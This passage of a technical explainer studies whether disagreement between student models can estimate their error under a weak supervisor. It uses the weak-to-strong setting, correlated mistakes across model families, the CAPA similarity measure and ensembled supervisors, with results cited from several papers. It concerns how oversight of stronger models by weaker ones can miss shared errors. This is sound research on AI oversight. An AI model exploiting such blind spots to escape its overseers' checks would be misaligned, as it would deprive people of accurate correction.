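Training more copies makes the estimate of disagreement more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose the copies split evenly on a tenth of all inputs and agree on the rest, so that any two disagree on about 5 percent. With a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for one pair and falls to about 0.5 for the average over very many pairs. It can't fall further without adding questions, because every pair answers the same sample, which may include too many or too few of the disputed inputs.

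These margins are small compared with the gaps between disagreement and error on most of the RoBERTa tasks. On BoolQ, a test of 1,000 questions would put the disagreement rate at 5.2 percent, give or take 1.4 points, while the error is 15 percent. Adding questions would reduce the margin but wouldn't close that gap.

Sampling error matters more when a developer compares training methods. If two methods had disagreement rates of 5 and 6 percent, each measured with one pair of copies and a separate sample of inputs, the developer would need about 4,000 inputs per method to reduce the 95 percent margin of error on the difference to one percentage point.

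## Models from different families and different supervisors

Copies that start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same labels can share most of their mistakes. A developer might hope to expose those mistakes by changing more than the seed. Each possible change still leaves the students something in common:

| What differs between the students | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Order of the training examples | Pretrained weights, training inputs, supervisor |
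| Inputs, labelled by the same supervisor | Pretrained weights, supervisor |
| Model family | Training inputs, supervisor, probably much of the pretraining text |
| Supervisor | Pretrained weights, any mistakes that both supervisors make |

The more two models' training differs, the less their mistakes generally overlap. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of classifiers, from pairs that differed only in their starting weights to pairs trained on different data sets. The share of inputs on which exactly one classifier was right grew as the training methods diverged. When a task has two possible answers, that share is the disagreement rate. But a higher disagreement rate is not always a better estimate of the error rate, because it can overshoot.

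### Two students with 20 percent error

Suppose two students each answer 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. Their disagreement depends on how many mistakes they share (both rates in percent):

| Share of one student's mistakes that the other shares | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| A fifth (independent mistakes) | 4 | 32 |
| Half | 10 | 20 |
| Nine tenths | 18 | 4 |

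If two students are each wrong on 20 percent of the questions and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent. Each is then wrong alone on 16 percent, so they disagree on 32 percent. If they share nine tenths of their mistakes, each is wrong alone on only 2 percent, and they disagree on 4 percent.

A developer whose copies are in the bottom row needs students that share fewer mistakes. But if the new students make independent mistakes, their disagreement will be 12 points too high.

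### New order, new inputs

Changing the order of the examples makes the students differ least, because both still learn from the same inputs with the same labels. For lightly fine-tuned models, it often produced too little variation to reveal a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Training the students on separate inputs is a bigger change and removes mistakes that depend on which examples a student saw. Image networks trained on separate, correctly labelled images disagreed more than networks trained on the same images, and their disagreement was closer to their error.

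The supervisor's systematic mistakes remain, because the same labelling rule produced both sets. Suppose the supervisor accepts every false claim that cites a scientific journal, and such claims make up 5 percent of inputs. If the developer splits 20,000 inputs into two sets, each student sees about 500 of these claims, all wrongly labelled as true. Both students can learn this mistake even though they share no training examples. Labelling more inputs would only give them more examples of the mistake.

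Even without a weak supervisor, training on the same examples may explain few of the mistakes that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal features of different language models to judge whether claims were true, using correct labels. They then retrained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data. The correlation between the probes' errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and hardly changed for the other. The share of false claims that both probes accepted didn't fall for either type.

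### Students from different families

A model family, such as Llama or Qwen, is a group of models with a common design and usually a common developer. Students from different families don't share pretrained weights, so different mistakes may be easy for them to learn. Two such students can still learn the same mistake if it is in the labels and both can recognise the pattern.

Language models from different families also share many mistakes, even without a common supervisor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42.3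 percent, against 12.7 percent for random picks.

Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer is.

For the HuggingFace models, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. Choosing two students from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes, particularly if both are accurate.

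One pair of models on Helm shows how badly disagreement can fail to reveal errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those questions. They disagreed on less than 0.2 percent of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

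The 60 percent figure alone doesn't determine whether disagreement is too high or too low, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. Let e be the average error of two models, b the share of inputs on which both are wrong, and a the fraction of those inputs on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

Dis = 2e − b(1 + a).

With e = 20 percent and a = 0.6, the models disagree on 24 percent of inputs if both are wrong on the same 10 percent, and on 16 percent if both are wrong on the same 15 percent. Disagreement equals the 20 percent error rate when both are wrong on the same 12.5 percent.

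Consulting more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

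Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. The 5.2 percent is imprecise because it rests on so few problems. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together.

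Some apparent shared mistakes are errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. For seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of the seven the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The official answer was right for most of the 160 questions, though.

### Less correlation, but nearly as many shared mistakes

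Gorbett and colleagues directly measured the effect of pairing models from different families, using 15 models from five families. For one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. For the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

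Two models can both be wrong by coincidence as well as through correlation. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lowering ρ shrinks only the second term, and a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit by raising the first. Shared mistakes ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent of false claims across individual pairs, a much larger difference than the effect of family.

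If two models each wrongly accept 20 percent of false claims, the formula gives a disagreement rate on those claims of 32 · (1 − ρ) percent. At a correlation of 0.36, the rate would be 20.5 percent, almost exactly the error rate, and at 0.26 it would be 23.7 percent. So using models from different families would make disagreement a worse estimate of error in this example, even though the models share fewer mistakes. These correlations are averages for models trained on correct labels, and students of one weak supervisor would probably have more highly correlated errors.

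Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without labels. They give each model two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share a mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30 to 78 percent of the shared mistakes in their written answers, depending on the data set. Students that have learned a consistent but false rule from their supervisor would pass the check.

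### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. If two models make independent mistakes, both are right on 81 percent of questions when each has 90 percent accuracy, but on only 25 percent when each has 50 percent accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy explains. They call the measure CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

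CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. This measure treats two models that give an answer probabilities of 49 and 51 percent as similar, even though their top answers differ.

The expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer, either both right or both choosing the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, 1 for the greatest possible similarity, and negative for models that agree less often.

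In the example of two students with 20 percent error, the students would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If we count only their chosen answers, CAPA is 0 when they disagree on 32 percent of questions and 0.875 when they disagree on 4 percent. When disagreement equals error, at 20 percent, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Disagreement overstates the error when CAPA is below 0.375 and understates it when CAPA is higher.

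The developer can't use this threshold without correct labels, because the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy. The threshold also changes with the students' error rate, and is 0.47 for two students with 5 percent error.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't seem to explain it. If the trend continues, disagreement between families could change from an overestimate of the error to an underestimate as models improve.

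Tieman and Markou look for dissimilar models without using labels. They measure how much better two models' responses to ordinary chat prompts compress together than separately, after adjusting for length and for which characters the responses contain. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar responses shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou attribute this modest effect partly to how little the models differed, even across 20 providers.

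### A student unlike its supervisor

The similarity between a student and its supervisor also matters. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original study's language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before training each student, they measured its CAPA with the supervisor.

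Goel and colleagues found that students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Part of this arises because a student much less accurate than its supervisor has more to learn and is also less similar to it. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still clear. They point out that a correlation doesn't establish that dissimilarity causes the gain.

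The average accuracies were (in percent):

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3 |
| Right whenever the supervisor or the correctly trained student is right | 89.2 |

The last row is higher than the one above it because the supervisors got some questions right that even the correctly trained students got wrong. The weakly trained students were right on 42.2 percent of the questions that only the supervisor got right, and on 71.9 percent of those that only the correctly trained student got right. Since the questions have two answers, the weakly trained students repeated the supervisor's mistake on the remaining 28.1 percent of that second group.

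These averages don't tell us whether two students would repeat the same mistakes or correct the same ones.

### Changing the supervisor

Giving each student its own supervisor is the only one of the four changes that removes the shared source of systematic mistakes. It works only if the supervisors make different mistakes. If two small language models both label the same myths as true, for example, both students will learn those myths.

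Suppose two students each imitate a different supervisor perfectly, and each supervisor is wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions. The students then disagree as often as the supervisors do, so the developer could have counted the disagreements before training either student. The rate is 32 percent if the supervisors' mistakes are independent and 4 percent if the supervisors share nine tenths of their mistakes.

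If students don't imitate their supervisors perfectly, their disagreement with each other can differ from the disagreement between the supervisors. By the triangle inequality, the difference is at most Mis₁ + Mis₂, where Mis₁ and Mis₂ are the students' misfits, the fractions of questions on which they depart from their own supervisors. If the supervisors disagree on 4 percent of questions and each student has a misfit of 3 percent, the students can disagree on at most 10 percent.

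Developers more often combine several supervisors into one, which serves a different purpose. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026) train up to five weak models in turn, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same correctly labelled data. They train each new model with more emphasis on the pieces of text that earlier ones predicted wrongly. The weak models then answer new questions together, with more weight on those that made fewer errors, and the student trains on these joint answers.

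In one set of tests, the weak models had 3 billion parameters and the student 7 billion (accuracy in percent):

| Data set | One weak model | Combined weak models | Student of one | Student of the combination | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz (questions about cause and effect) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
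| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

The method uses correct labels as well as weak ones. Half of each data set kept its correct labels, and both the weak models and the student trained on that half. Agrawal and colleagues also used a small held-out labelled set to decide how many weak models to combine. A developer with such a set could use some of it to check answers on which all the students agree.

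Combining supervisors' answers by vote makes the labels more accurate, but it does little to help the disagreement count expose the remaining mistakes, because every student learns from the same labels. To expose those mistakes, the developer would have to train a separate student on each supervisor's labels and give up the more accurate combined ones.

The choice of supervisors also depends on the student, because a student doesn't inherit errors that it can't represent. In Li and Cai's simulations with linear regression students, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when they were structured. Correct labels also help in weighting the supervisors. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from poor weights shrinks at least as fast as (m − 1)/n, however many features the student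 has.

### Disagreement that is too high

Students from different model families or with different supervisors often have different error rates, and their disagreement rate can't equal both. If one student is wrong on 10 percent of inputs and another on 30 percent, they must disagree on at least 20 percent, which is twice the first student's error rate. They can disagree on as many as 40 percent, which would overstate both error rates.

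When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, a model's measured error was its disagreement with the grader. Graders understated the error of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and overstated the error of more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong.

Agreement between fine-tuned models from different families predicts performance well on some tasks and poorly on others. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* pooled GPT, OPT and Llama models and used their agreement directly as an estimate of performance. The estimates were off by 0.6 and 2.5 percent of the true value on two tests with sentence pairs, but by 23 to 27 percent on four tests with questions about a passage. These models learned from correct labels, so a weak supervisor can't explain the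 large errors.

A model from a second family can still help a developer decide which answers to check. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, scored one model's answers by how unlikely they were according to another model. On a broad test of knowledge, a wrong answer received a higher score than a right one 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent when the score was the first model's own uncertainty. Models of similar size but different design were enough, though on a trivia test a model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better. Because the cross-model score ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, it can be useful even when the disagreement rate is far from the error rate.
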